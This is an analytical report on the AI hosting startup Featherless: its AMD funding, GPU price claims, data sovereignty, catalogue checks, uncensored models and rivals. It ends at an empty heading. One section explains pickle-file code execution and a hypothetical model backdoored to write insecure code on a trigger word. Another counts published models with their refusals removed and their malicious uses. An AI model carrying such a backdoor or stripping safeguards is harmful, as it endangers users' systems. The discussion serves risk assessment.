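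In June 2026, AMD Ventures and the investment firm Magnetar co-led a much larger round, a $350 million Series B for TensorWave. The round valued TensorWave at $1.55 billion, nearly four times its value a year earlier, according to *TensorWave raises $350M as AMD funds its Nvidia rival* (Dina, 2026). TensorWave already had 8,192 MI325X GPUs running in a single cluster and planned to spend part of the money on MI355Xs.

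Featherless already knew AMD's chips well and had chosen to use them before AMD invested. By May 2025, it had trained an early version of its 72-billion-parameter RWKV model on 16 of AMD's MI300X GPUs, according to TensorWave's *Slash Inference Costs 100x on AMD GPUs*. Featherless is a TensorWave customer. In TensorWave's announcement of its next AMD system, Cheah said Featherless chose TensorWave because "they understand AMD infrastructure" better than most clouds do.

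### Does AMD's money come back as sales?

AMD owns part of both Featherless and TensorWave. Featherless rents GPUs from TensorWave, which buys them from AMD, so some of the money AMD invests in the two companies returns to it as revenue.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 million in a startup, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's GPUs. The chipmaker reports $100 million in sales and owns shares that cost it $100 million. If the startup succeeds, the chipmaker has gained a customer and a valuable investment, but if it fails, the shares are worthless and the chipmaker has in effect given the GPUs away. Until then, demand for its chips looks stronger than it is. When many AI companies depend on this kind of funding, a fall in investment can reduce both the chipmaker's sales and the value of the shares it owns.

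AMD made a much bigger deal with OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, and in return AMD gave it a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The warrant works like a rebate paid in shares. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) estimate that this rebate could reach 105%, which would mean the shares could be worth more than OpenAI pays for the hardware.

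AMD gives OpenAI its own shares under their deal, whereas it pays cash for shares in Featherless. Both deals can make it easier for the customer to choose AMD. But OpenAI's warrant depends explicitly on OpenAI installing AMD's chips, and no public source shows that Featherless has promised to buy or rent any. Featherless describes a "strategic partnership" and full support for ROCm, but doesn't mention a quantity, a minimum payment or an exclusive arrangement. The companies haven't published the partnership's terms, so a private commitment is possible.

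Investments like AMD's stake in Featherless are common. Nvidia, for example, has invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia GPUs and rents them out. Startups often want a supplier as an investor, especially when chips are scarce. Using AMD's hardware doesn't show that AMD influences a company. Fireworks, a much larger competitor of Featherless, also rents AMD GPUs from TensorWave.

AMD probably invested to get a working example of many open models running on ROCm, early knowledge of what goes wrong, and a share of the profits if Featherless does well. Direct sales to Featherless can't be its main reason, because they would be tiny for AMD. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X* puts the retail price of renting the chip at about $1.60 an hour. If Featherless spent its entire $20 million at that price, it could rent about 1,400 MI325Xs for a year. Including their share of cooling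 and other equipment, the chips would draw about 2.4 megawatts, or one 2,500th of the 6 gigawatts that OpenAI agreed to install.

### Is Featherless "unaligned"?

Featherless is not financially independent of chipmakers. The announcement that called it unaligned also named AMD Ventures as a lead investor and described the partnership with AMD. The claim that Featherless is unaligned makes more sense, and has better evidence, if it means that customers can choose between different companies' chips.

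In September 2026, Featherless listed five GPUs for dedicated use, four from Nvidia (the B300, B200, H100 and RTX PRO 6000) and one from AMD (the MI325X). By December it had added AMD's MI355X and said that all the GPUs were in stock. It also advised customers whose software depends heavily on CUDA to stay with Nvidia. A company that had agreed to promote AMD's chips would be unlikely to say this so plainly.

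But Featherless does steer other customers towards AMD. It calls the MI325X its "best price per token", uses it for the $7,500 GLM node and says that AMD usually makes more economic sense. It also offers the MI325X through its GPU rental service, made public on 4 December 2026, and compares the chip's price favourably with that of Nvidia's H100. On its page for dedicated GPUs, the company advertises itself as "AMD & Airbus backed", which fits poorly with its claim to be unaligned.

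Featherless says it runs GLM 5.2 on AMD's chips because it has a supply of them, has optimised the model for them, and can offer a lowest monthly price of $7,500 with them, compared with the $20,000 it quotes for eight H100s. A host with no ties to AMD could have the same reasons. But a chipmaker that owns part of a startup can also help it get chips sooner or more cheaply, and Cheah agreed in his interview with Latka that such investors help during shortages. Outsiders can't tell how much of Featherless's preference comes from the hardware itself and how much from AMD's help.

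The choice is also less visible on the shared service, which most customers use, because Featherless assigns the hardware and doesn't publish how much traffic runs on each company's chips. Those figures would be the best test of its neutrality. If Featherless moved a model to AMD even though Nvidia could run it more cheaply at the same speed, that would suggest AMD was influencing its decisions. No public evidence shows this happening. Featherless can fairly say it supports both companies' chips, but "unaligned" is the wrong word for a company that AMD partly owns.

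### Is the MI325X really 80% cheaper than an H100?

Featherless offers the MI325X through its new rental service at $3.29 or $2.59 an hour, and claims that the chip's memory costs 74% to 80% less per gigabyte than an H100's. The arithmetic is right. The MI325X has 256 GB of memory, so each gigabyte costs 1.29 or 1.01 cents an hour. The H100 in the comparison costs $3.95 an hour and has 80 GB, so each gigabyte costs 4.94 cents an hour.

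Memory is the right thing to compare if a customer mainly needs room for a very large model. GLM 5.3 takes up 753 GB in FP8. It fits on four MI325Xs, which cost $10.36 to $13.16 an hour, but would need at least ten H100s, which cost $39.50 an hour. Memory is also valuable to Featherless because the company offers so many rarely used models. One MI325X can hold the weights of three 70-billion-parameter models in FP8, compared with only one on an H100.

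Comparing the MI325X with the H100 favors AMD, though. SemiAnalysis considers the H200, which has 141 GB of memory, the MI325X's closest competitor. If an H200 also cost $3.95 an hour, the MI325X's advantage per gigabyte would fall to between 54% and 64%.

Most customers want tokens, however, and extra memory doesn't necessarily produce more of them. Featherless's own plans page illustrates this with the number of tokens each GPU can supply in a month:

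| GPU | Memory | gpt-oss-120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 1.5 billion | 1 billion |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 500 million | 675 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 1 billion | 700 million |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | Not available | 10 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 200 million | 70 million |

The B200 has 30% less memory than the MI325X but produces twice as many tokens on gpt-oss-120B. The RTX PRO 6000 has more memory than the H100 but produces only a seventh as many tokens on Gemma. Choosing a GPU by the price of its memory could therefore mean paying more per token.

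By the company's own figures, the MI325X is also cheaper than the H100 per token, calculated as the monthly rent divided by the number of tokens. At 730 hours a month, an MI325X costs $2,402 or $1,891, depending on the hourly rate, and an H100 at $3.95 an hour costs $2,884. On gpt-oss-120B, that comes to $4.80 or $3.78 per million tokens for the MI325X and $14.42 for the H100, a saving of 67% to 74%. On Gemma, the saving is more than 90%.

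Independent measurements contradict those figures for gpt-oss-120B. According to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — H100 vs MI325X*, when each user receives 54 tokens a second, an H100 processes 8,610 tokens a second, counting input and output, and an MI325X processes 4,542. At those rates, the H100 could process about 22.6 billion tokens a month, more than 100 times the figure in Featherless's table, and the MI325X about 11.9 billion.

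Featherless's numbers therefore can't be the hardware's maximum. In an earlier version of the table, from Featherless AI, they are labeled "token volumes supported", which might mean how much normal, uneven use the company is willing to promise. Memory could also explain part of the difference. The weights of gpt-oss-120B take up about 60 GB in OpenAI's 4-bit release. That leaves about 20 GB on an H100 for users' conversations, compared with nearly 200 GB on an MI325X. Very long conversations would fill the H100's memory much sooner than the 8,000-token prompts in SemiAnalysis's test.

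The advantage also varies by model. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* mostly show the MI325X ahead. Both use a giant cloud company's estimated cost of owning each chip, which is $1.17 an hour for the H100 and $1.10 for the MI325X. The next table uses the rental prices instead to give the cost per million tokens.

| Model and speed per user | H100 at $3.95 | MI325X at $3.29 | MI325X at $2.59 |
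|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, 54 tokens/s | $0.13 | $0.20 | $0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 58 tokens/s | $0.95 | $0.69 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1, 50 tokens/s | $6.52 | $4.07 | $3.20 |

The MI325X saves 27% to 43% on Llama and 38% to 51% on DeepSeek R1, but costs 24% to 58% more on gpt-oss-120B. It would have to rent for less than $2.08 an hour to match the H100 on that model. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — H100 vs MI325X Performance per Dollar* also found the H100 cheaper per token on that model with 1,000-token prompts. None of these results matches Featherless's saving of up to 80%. The MI325X cost about twice as much per token as the H200 on earlier Kimi models.

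Some of the shortfall is probably due to software. The speed of generating tokens depends heavily on how fast a GPU reads its memory, and the MI325X reads 6 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. At the rental prices, each unit of memory speed costs 53% to 63% less on the AMD chip. The measured savings on Llama and DeepSeek R1 are smaller than that, and on gpt-oss-120B the advantage disappears. Featherless's own tuning may let its managed service do better than these tests, but someone who rents a bare GPU by the hour may have to do the tuning themselves.

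The MI325X is also no longer AMD's newest chip. The MI355X followed it, and the MI455X became the top of the range in July 2026, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026). The MI325X can't calculate in FP4, a 4-bit format that speeds up newer chips. In AMD's MLPerf results, the MI355X was 3.1 times as fast as the MI325X on Llama 2 70B, partly thanks to FP4. Signal65 puts the MI355X's average rental price at $4.71 an hour, only 1.4 to 1.8 times what Featherless charges for the MI325X. For a model that runs well in FP4, the newer chip could therefore produce cheaper tokens despite its higher hourly price.

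## What independence do customers get, and who checks the models?

Featherless presents its service as a way to avoid depending on a few large AI companies. In its funding announcement, the company offered businesses "AI independence" and, in the version Tech.eu published, "sovereign AI that respects jurisdictional boundaries and data privacy". Cheah explained the term in an August 2026 TechRadar opinion piece, *Why open source AI is worth fighting for*. He wants customers to control "their own data, their own models, and their own jurisdictions" instead of leasing AI from someone else.

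A customer can be dependent on the company that made a model, the company that hosts it, or a government with power over either. Open weights protect customers well against the maker but only partly against governments. Their protection against the host varies with the size of the model.

### Why Airbus Ventures and BMW i Ventures invested

Manufacturers have good reasons to want this kind of control. An aircraft maker can't send its design files and military contracts to just any cloud service. Its engineers may also need the models they rely on to behave the same way for years. Airbus (2026) says it has helped lead Gaia-X, a European project for secure data exchange, since 2021. In November 2025 it became a founding member of an alliance that lobbies for European cloud and digital services.

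The two venture arms mostly gave other reasons for investing. Airbus Ventures, quoted by Salivio, expects AI adoption to depend on "millions of specialized, fine-tuned models" and believes Featherless has made it affordable to serve them. At the seed round, Featherless reported, Airbus Ventures stressed that transformers are inefficient and support many languages poorly. BMW i Ventures said in the 2026 announcement that companies want more control over where their data is kept, but the longer post by Sage and Huang is about low costs and doesn't mention sovereignty. Panache Ventures came closest to Cheah's argument, warning that "a few players from one country" could dominate AI.

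No public source names Airbus or BMW as a Featherless customer. If either were one, an investor would probably have mentioned it, since 500 Global said in the seed announcement that companies in its portfolio were "avid users".

Airbus has bought sovereign AI from Mistral, a French company that makes its own models. On 28 May 2026, four weeks after the Series A announcement, Airbus (2026) said it would license all of Mistral's products. Airbus can run them on its own premises or in clouds it trusts, including for military work, and it gets a say in what Mistral develops. A company that hosts other people's models can't offer that influence. Airbus might still use Featherless for less sensitive work.

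### Independence from the model's maker

The maker of a closed model can raise its price, change how it behaves or stop offering it, and customers have to accept the change or leave. The maker of an open-weight model can't impose such changes on people who already have the weights. If DeepSeek shut down, its published models would still run on any suitable machine that had a copy.

But someone needs to have kept a copy of the model. Developers and hosting sites can delete files, and a rare fine-tune may exist in only one place. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that one Hugging Face account with 936 repackaged models disappeared between the data collection and the report. Featherless loads models that other people publish, so a customer who depends on an unusual one should download it while it is still available.

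Customers also have to follow the licence set by a model's maker. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the MIT licence, one of the most permissive, but *China is rewriting the rules of open-source software* (Tong, 2026) warns that Chinese open-source licences can carry conditions Western users may not expect. A company that uses several models has to check each licence separately.

Model makers usually keep their training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes an exception, a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. Featherless lists that model, Apertus, in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Cheah told Stan that Featherless is also working on a model for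 a country he did not name.

Customers who avoid closed models give up some capability. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters for many business tasks, but a customer who needs the strongest model available still depends on the company that makes it.

### Independence from the host

Cheah's main argument is that customers can always leave. He told Stan that if he took a dislike to a customer, or his government told him to cut off their access, "you can just download the model and take it somewhere else". This is true for open-weight models, since Featherless can't stop anyone from using public files. But the customer then needs a machine that can run the model.

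Small models are easy to move. At one byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 GB, which fits on many gaming graphics cards. Featherless lists the largest model in its catalogue, Kimi K3, with 2,780 billion parameters, so its weights need 2,780 GB at the same precision. Eleven MI325X GPUs, with 256 GB each, hold 2,816 GB, which would leave only 36 GB for everyone's conversations, so twelve would be more realistic. GPU servers usually hold eight, so the customer would need two servers with a fast connection between them, and someone who knows how to run a model across both.

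Featherless recommends eight to twelve MI325Xs for Kimi K3. Eight have 2,048 GB of memory in total, so the smaller setup must store each weight in fewer than eight bits. In a 4-bit format, the weights would take up about 1,390 GB and fit on one server, perhaps with some loss of quality.

Moving is much easier if another company already hosts the model. In September 2026, Fireworks sold Kimi K3 at the same price per token as Featherless. Most hosts accept requests in the same format, so a customer could switch by changing the address, password and model name in its software. The hardest models to move are therefore large ones that few people use. The table assumes that an MI325X rents for $1.60 an hour, the retail price SemiAnalysis gives, and runs all month.

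| What the customer uses | Where it could go | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any model with 8 billion parameters | The customer's own computer | Electricity, if the computer is good enough |
| A rare fine-tune with 70 billion parameters | One rented MI325X | $1,200 a month |
| Kimi K3 through an API | Another host | The same price per token |
| Kimi K3 on the customer's own GPUs | Twelve rented MI325Xs | $14,000 a month |

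Someone who uses the rare fine-tune on Featherless's $25 plan would pay nearly 50 times as much to keep it running elsewhere. Renting the GPU by the hour would be far cheaper, but the customer would have to set up the model and wait for it to load. Featherless can offer the low price and convenience because it shares GPUs among many models, an arrangement customers can't take with them if they leave.

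The model may also behave slightly differently after the move. Featherless rounds the weights of most models to FP8, so a host that uses the original 16-bit weights will sometimes produce different answers. A business that has tested its software on one version should test it again on the other.

Customers may have to move at short notice. Featherless's June 2024 terms let it end anyone's use at any time, for any reason, as long as it tells them. It can also drop support for a whole architecture, which would remove every model built on it. It accepts no liability for any resulting losses. Such terms are common for a young online service, and customers who rent dedicated GPUs can get firmer promises in their contracts. Featherless aims for those contracts to last twelve months, which also makes it harder for the customer to leave.

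### What does hosting in the EU settle?

Featherless lets customers with dedicated GPUs keep their data in the US, the EU or Southeast Asia. For a European business, a server in the EU shortens the distance the data travels. It also avoids some of the legal work that the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires before a company can send personal data abroad.

A government can have authority over a cloud company even if the company's servers are in another country. Featherless is based in San Francisco, registered in Delaware and uses New York law for its contracts. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a valid warrant or order can require a cloud company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The law very probably applies to Featherless.

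If a German manufacturer ran its own fine-tuned model on a Featherless server in Frankfurt, an American court could still order Featherless to hand over the model's weights and any stored files. If those files contained personal data, the American order alone would not justify releasing them under the GDPR, so Featherless could face conflicting legal demands. American authorities need legal grounds for each order, and American law can also reach European companies that do business in the US. But a customer worried mainly about American jurisdiction gains little by choosing an EU server run by an American company.

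Featherless says it never stores prompts or answers. If that is true, it protects customers better than storing the data in Europe would, because a legal order for past conversations would produce only account details and usage figures. A private model would still be exposed, because Featherless has to keep the model's weights to run it.

Featherless also relies on other American companies. Its *Trust Center* lists AWS, Cloudflare and DigitalOcean among the outside firms that may process its data. It also lists OpenRouter and Replicate, which sell access to AI models like Featherless does, but doesn't explain what they do for Featherless. If Featherless passes some requests on to them, its promise not to store prompts also depends on what they do with those requests.

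Featherless' *Privacy Policy* (2024) states that the company does not transfer personal data internationally. This is hard to accept as written, because the company also collects customers' email addresses and payment details. A customer in France who signs up with the San Francisco company presumably sends both abroad.

Customers mostly have to rely on Featherless's own account of its security until an audit is finished. The company has hired a firm for a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which outside auditors check whether a company's security measures worked over a period of months. The period began on 1 September 2026, and Featherless expects the result by the end of March 2027.

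A government could also order Featherless to stop serving a customer, as Cheah acknowledged, or restrict open models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning them in summer 2026 and decided against it. Customers are fully protected from the host's government only if they run the model on their own machines, which is usually possible only with open weights.

### China's draft export controls

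Many of the best models on Featherless come from China, including Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The weights Featherless already hosts would therefore be unaffected. China couldn't recall them anyway, because people all over the world have copies.

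The draft matters more for future models. A Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), lists the conditions under which the core technology of a large model would count as restricted. Any one of these is enough:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- The model has at least 2,000 billion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3 is over the size limit, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under it but ranks in the top ten. Both are exempt from the controls because their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the limit but is not exempt, because its weights are not public.

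A future model that met any of these conditions would need a licence before its maker could release the weights. The commerce ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as the maker applied (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Makers have had to register some exports since the day of the proposal. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October, an early sign consistent with the ministry's promise.

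Still, the licence would give Beijing a convenient way to refuse permission. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and the final rules may differ. Featherless customers can count on keeping the current GLM or Kimi, but they can't be sure of getting the next version. If they don't get it, their model would fall behind gradually rather than become unavailable, which would leave them time to switch to one from another country.

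### How a model gets into the catalogue

Featherless automatically adds any compatible public model on Hugging Face with at least 100 downloads, and users can ask for less popular ones. A model must have a model card, which is a page where its maker describes it, and its weights must be in the safetensors format.

Checking the file format is the most useful of these checks. Many older models come as pickle files, the Python programming language's standard format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, which the computer runs when it opens the file. An attacker can add an instruction that copies the server's passwords to another machine, and the server will run it before anyone has sent the model a prompt. This would be especially dangerous for Featherless, which loads thousands of strangers' files onto shared servers.

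A safetensors file contains only a list of the model's tables, with the size and position of each, followed by the numbers in them, so the loading program has no instructions to carry out. Featherless also requires models to match a supported architecture, which probably helps because the company can then run them with its own code instead of the uploader's.

None of this shows how a model will behave. Someone could train a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain word, and it would load as safely as any other because the harm would be in the values of the weights. The model's maker could leave this out of the model card. A download count measures only popularity, and the maker could supply the first 100 downloads. Featherless does not list a behaviour test among its requirements, and it could hardly examine tens of thousands of models by hand.

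Light checks are consistent with Cheah's aims. He told Stan that he doesn't want "another billionaire or trillionaire deciding which AI model you're allowed to use", and a host that rejected models for what they might write would be deciding that. Customers have to judge the models themselves instead, which a bank might be able to do but a hobbyist choosing from a list probably can't.

### Models without safety training

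Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making weapons. Anyone with the weights can remove these refusals by training the model further or altering it, and many people publish the resulting "uncensored" models.

Featherless hosts and advertises such models. In July 2026, Featherless (2026) counted 781 of them, about 2% of its catalogue, and recommended some for fiction, role-play and security research. A novelist may want a violent scene that an ordinary model won't write. A security tester may need to understand an attack to prevent it, but the same model will also help someone who wants to carry it out.

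10a Labs, a security company, found 3,471 original models of this kind uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. People published about 89 a month until late 2025, when a new tool made the process much easier, and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs also found 8,164 compressed copies. Featherless accepts only full 16-bit weights, so it would reject most of the copies, but the originals can qualify.

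The 100-download threshold does little to keep out uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used a broader search, found 11,598 of them, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average, but many of the others must also have passed 100 downloads. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the 11,598 as unsuitable for some audiences.

10a Labs looked at 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend one of these models. It judged 411 of them, or 25%, to be explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. These figures don't measure how many people use each program or how much harm it does.

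Featherless is probably a minor route for this kind of misuse. Forty-three percent of the programs mention Ollama, which people normally use to run models on their own computers, where no host can see what they do. About 41% of the models have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. If Featherless removed every uncensored model, most of these programs would still work. Featherless makes the most difference with larger models, which are more capable and which few people could otherwise afford to run.

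### The case for and against keeping no records

Featherless says in *Privacy and Logging* (2026) that it does not log prompts or answers sent through its API. It does count each customer's prompts and tokens.

Many customers have good reasons to want this. People give language models medical questions, legal problems and unreleased code. If a company keeps those prompts, a hacker can steal them or a court can order the company to hand them over. Featherless promotes the policy in particular to users of uncensored models, some of whom write legal but embarrassing things.

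The policy also makes misuse hard to detect. A request for malware can use as many tokens as a request for a recipe, so Featherless can't distinguish them by usage counts. It could notice an account sending an unusual number of requests, but not what they were for. If the police found a piece of malware and asked which customer had generated it, the company would have nothing to search.

Other hosts handle customers' prompts differently. On its standard plans, Wafer may keep prompts for up to 30 days to investigate abuse, after removing most of the information that links them to an account. It also sells a plan under which it keeps nothing. The Inference Cooperative, which its members govern, offers models in encrypted enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read.

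A host can also check prompts without keeping them. DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy* says Anthropic deletes the text after its model has answered, with exceptions for legal requirements and malicious use, but may run software that looks for dangerous requests. Featherless could likewise block the worst requests while storing nothing about the others, but it doesn't mention such a system in its privacy policy or on its logging page. The software would make mistakes, and a filter strict enough to stop malware would annoy the security researchers Featherless is trying to attract.

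### Who is legally responsible?

Featherless puts most of the responsibility on its customers. Under its 2024 terms, they must obey the law and follow the licence of every model they use, and they must cover the company's costs if they fail to do either. Among other things, the terms ban spamming and presenting the output as a human's work. Together AI names more dangers in its terms, which specifically prohibit weapons development and making malware, according to ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy Restrictions*.

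Model makers often set their own rules for how their models may be used. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it studied published the uses they prohibited, but said little about how they enforced the rules. Enforcement is even harder when an open-weight model runs on someone else's servers, because the maker can't see the prompts, and Featherless has chosen not to keep them.

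The EU's AI Act gives makers of general-purpose models much clearer duties than it gives hosts. A maker must normally:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A maker that releases its model under a free and open-source licence usually needs only the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. Makers of these models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

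The Act has no separate category for a company that runs other people's models. It places these duties on whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. For a DeepSeek model on Featherless, that is DeepSeek. Featherless would have the same duties for a general-purpose model of its own, but its converted QRWKV models probably don't qualify. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its maker only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and the conversions took far less.

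The same guideline leaves a gap for uncensored models. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so the person who does it will rarely have a maker's duties under the Act. The original developer has those duties only for the model it released, and hosting the modified model does not give them to Featherless. Other laws still apply to anyone who uses the model to commit a crime.

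A business that builds a product on a hosted model has its own duties. If it sells software that screens job applicants, for example, the Act treats the software as high-risk and makes the business responsible for testing and documenting it. The Act also requires the business to agree in writing with its suppliers, possibly including Featherless, on the information and technical access it needs. Under the GDPR, the business needs a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf, and Featherless offers one on request.

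## Is $20 million enough against better-funded rivals?

The $20 million is enough to add a few hundred GPUs to a service built around rarely used models. It is far too little to compete on scale in hosting popular models, because rivals that host them have raised 5 to 75 times as much in a single round.

### Who are the rivals?

In the table below, the figures for Fal, Fireworks, Modal and Baseten come from *AI inference startup Fal doubles its value to $16B* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those for Marlowe come from *Marlowe raises a $277M seed* (Stanciuc, 2026), those for Infinity from *Infinity raises $15M to make any AI chip inference-ready* (Dina, 2026), and those for DeepInfra from a banner on its website.

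| Company | What it sells | Latest round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Open models by the token and on dedicated GPUs | $1.5 billion, July 2026 | $17.5 billion |
| Fal | Image, video and audio models for developers | $1.3 billion, October 2026 | $16 billion |
| Modal | A cloud on which developers run their own AI code | $750 million, October 2026 | $15.75 billion |
| Baseten | Systems on which companies deploy their models | Reported in November, not yet closed | $30 billion |
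| Marlowe | Data centres built for inference | $277 million seed, November 2026 | $1.15 billion |
| DeepInfra | Open models by the token | $107 million Series B | Not given |
| Featherless | Open models by subscription, by the token and on dedicated GPUs | $20 million Series A, closed December 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Infinity | Software that gets models running on any chip | $15 million seed, July 2026 | $100 million |

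Together AI, Fireworks and DeepInfra are direct rivals. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* advertises almost everything Featherless sells, plus batch inference (for work that can wait) and reserved capacity with guaranteed service levels. Baseten competes mainly for business customers. Contrary Research describes it as a cloud provider for companies that find it too hard to build their own AI infrastructure.

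Fal hardly competes with Featherless, since Fal's customers want pictures, video and sound, while most Featherless customers want text. Marlowe could even become a supplier to Featherless. Marlowe's first site, due to open in December 2026, uses chips from the startup Etched and will mainly serve one large AI coding company, but a second site with AMD chips should follow in the second quarter of 2027.

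Infinity, which raised about as much as Featherless, sells an AI agent called Ignition that it says can get models running on a new chip in days. If it can, other hosts could gain much of the advantage Featherless got from its own software work on AMD's chips by buying Ignition.

### What $20 million buys

Featherless lists an eight-GPU machine at $2.99 per GPU-hour, or about $26,200 per GPU for a year. At that price, $20 million would rent about 760 GPUs for a year if the company spent nothing on its thirty staff. At an assumed average salary of $10,000 a month, the staff would cost $3.6 million a year. After paying them, the company could rent about 630 GPUs for one year, or 240 for two.

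This estimate is a little pessimistic. Featherless presumably pays less for GPUs than it charges, and the same money would rent about 1,400 MI325Xs at their retail price. The company also has revenue, which in April would roughly have covered salaries. If revenue also paid for the company's existing GPUs, the $20 million could rent 300 more at the list price for about two and a half years.

The large rivals can afford far more than any of these figures. Fal's $1.3 billion would rent about 50,000 GPUs for a year at the same price, but Fal still ran short of computing power in the summer of 2026 and had to limit its customers' usage. Its chief executive, Burkay Gur, told Bloomberg that the companies with the most scale are the most likely to win.

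Cheah told Stan that inference could become a three-trillion-dollar market and that he would be happy with "one slice" of it. He had no plans to raise more money. He has run companies of more than a hundred people and does not want to do so again.

### Why sharing GPUs matters more to a small company

If Featherless spent the whole round on 760 GPUs and reserved one for each model, it could offer 760 models, less than 2% of its catalogue, and each would have to fit on a single GPU. If it shared the GPUs among all 40,000 of its models instead, and each model received one 20-second request an hour, only about 220 would be busy at any moment, according to the formula Xiang and colleagues used for Alibaba's service.

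A larger host has less need to share GPUs between models because it has more customers for each model. For the same rent, Featherless's GLM 5.2 machine produces about nine times as much output with 16 simultaneous requests as with one. A small host that can't attract that much traffic to one model is better off running another model on the GPUs whenever they're idle.

Sharing is still more efficient for a large company than for a small one. A host needs spare GPUs because demand fluctuates. If an average of 200 models are busy and requests arrive at random, the number stays below about 228 around 98% of the time, so the host needs 14% more GPUs than average demand requires. If the average is 2,000, the host needs only about 4.5% more, because the random peaks and dips partly cancel out.

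Fireworks or Together AI could therefore copy the method and run it at least as cheaply, especially now that Xiang and colleagues and others have published designs for it. They may not think it worth the trouble, because Featherless's entire annualized revenue in April was at most $6 million, less than 1% of the $800 million that Stanciuc reports for Fal. Such a small market gives Featherless some protection, but it also limits how far the company can grow without entering the business its rivals already dominate.

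### Is Featherless the largest provider on Hugging Face?

Featherless is the largest by number of models. It cited its 6,700 models when it called itself the "most extensive" language-model provider on Hugging Face in June 2025. Stan's description of it as the largest platform there also refers to its 40,000 models.

Featherless is well behind its rivals in traffic. Hugging Face publishes monthly request counts on each provider's profile page. The 2026 figures below come from late-May copies of the Featherless AI, Fireworks, Together AI, *Deep Infra Inc* and *OVHcloud* pages. The earlier figures come from Hugging Face's *Featherless Serverless LLM* and *Together* pages.

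| Provider | Monthly requests, late summer 2025 | Monthly requests, late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | No figure | 5,061,320 |
| Together AI | 4,043,020 | 2,709,397 |
| Featherless | 180,564 | 1,253,227 |
| DeepInfra | No figure | 606,041 |
| OVHcloud | No figure | 82,501 |

Fireworks had four times as many requests as Featherless, and Together AI had more than twice as many. Groq, which runs models on chips it designs itself, had about 2.6 million requests according to Hugging Face's *Groq*, though that figure may date from September. Hugging Face's own inference service had more than any of them, with 11.8 million in September 2025, according to Hugging Face's *hf-inference*.

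The claim to be the fastest-growing provider is plausible but unproven. Chowdhry (2026), in Pulse 2.0's *Featherless*, repeated it when the company announced the round. Featherless's requests rose about sevenfold in roughly nine months, while Together AI's fell by a third. But OVHcloud, a French cloud company, had 82,501 requests in one copy of its page and 614,823 in another, also about a sevenfold difference. Monthly counts that vary this much cannot establish a ranking from two dates, and only two of the providers have figures for both dates.

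Request counts are also a poor measure of a company's size. A request might be a one-line question or a 100,000-token programming session. According to Hugging Face's *fal*, Fal had 344,788 monthly requests in the spring of 2026. That is about a quarter as many as Featherless, although Fal's revenue is more than a hundred times as large. Most of Fal's customers evidently don't reach it through Hugging Face.

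The same is probably true of Featherless. Its 1.25 million requests a month average about one every two seconds. If each took 20 seconds, only about ten would be running at once, far too few to account for the company's revenue. Its other outside channel, OpenRouter, seems even smaller. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosts and lists only one Featherless model, QRWKV-72B, which gets too few requests for OpenRouter to chart.

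How Hugging Face routes requests also limits Featherless's traffic. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* lists 18 providers, and if a user doesn't choose one, the request goes to whichever generates tokens fastest for that model. Featherless has rarely been the fastest, so requests for popular models will usually go to a rival unless the user selects Featherless or asks for the cheapest provider. Featherless gets the request by default when no other provider hosts the model, which is often the case for niche models and fine-tunes, according to Latka's profile of the company.

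### Demand for open models in 2026

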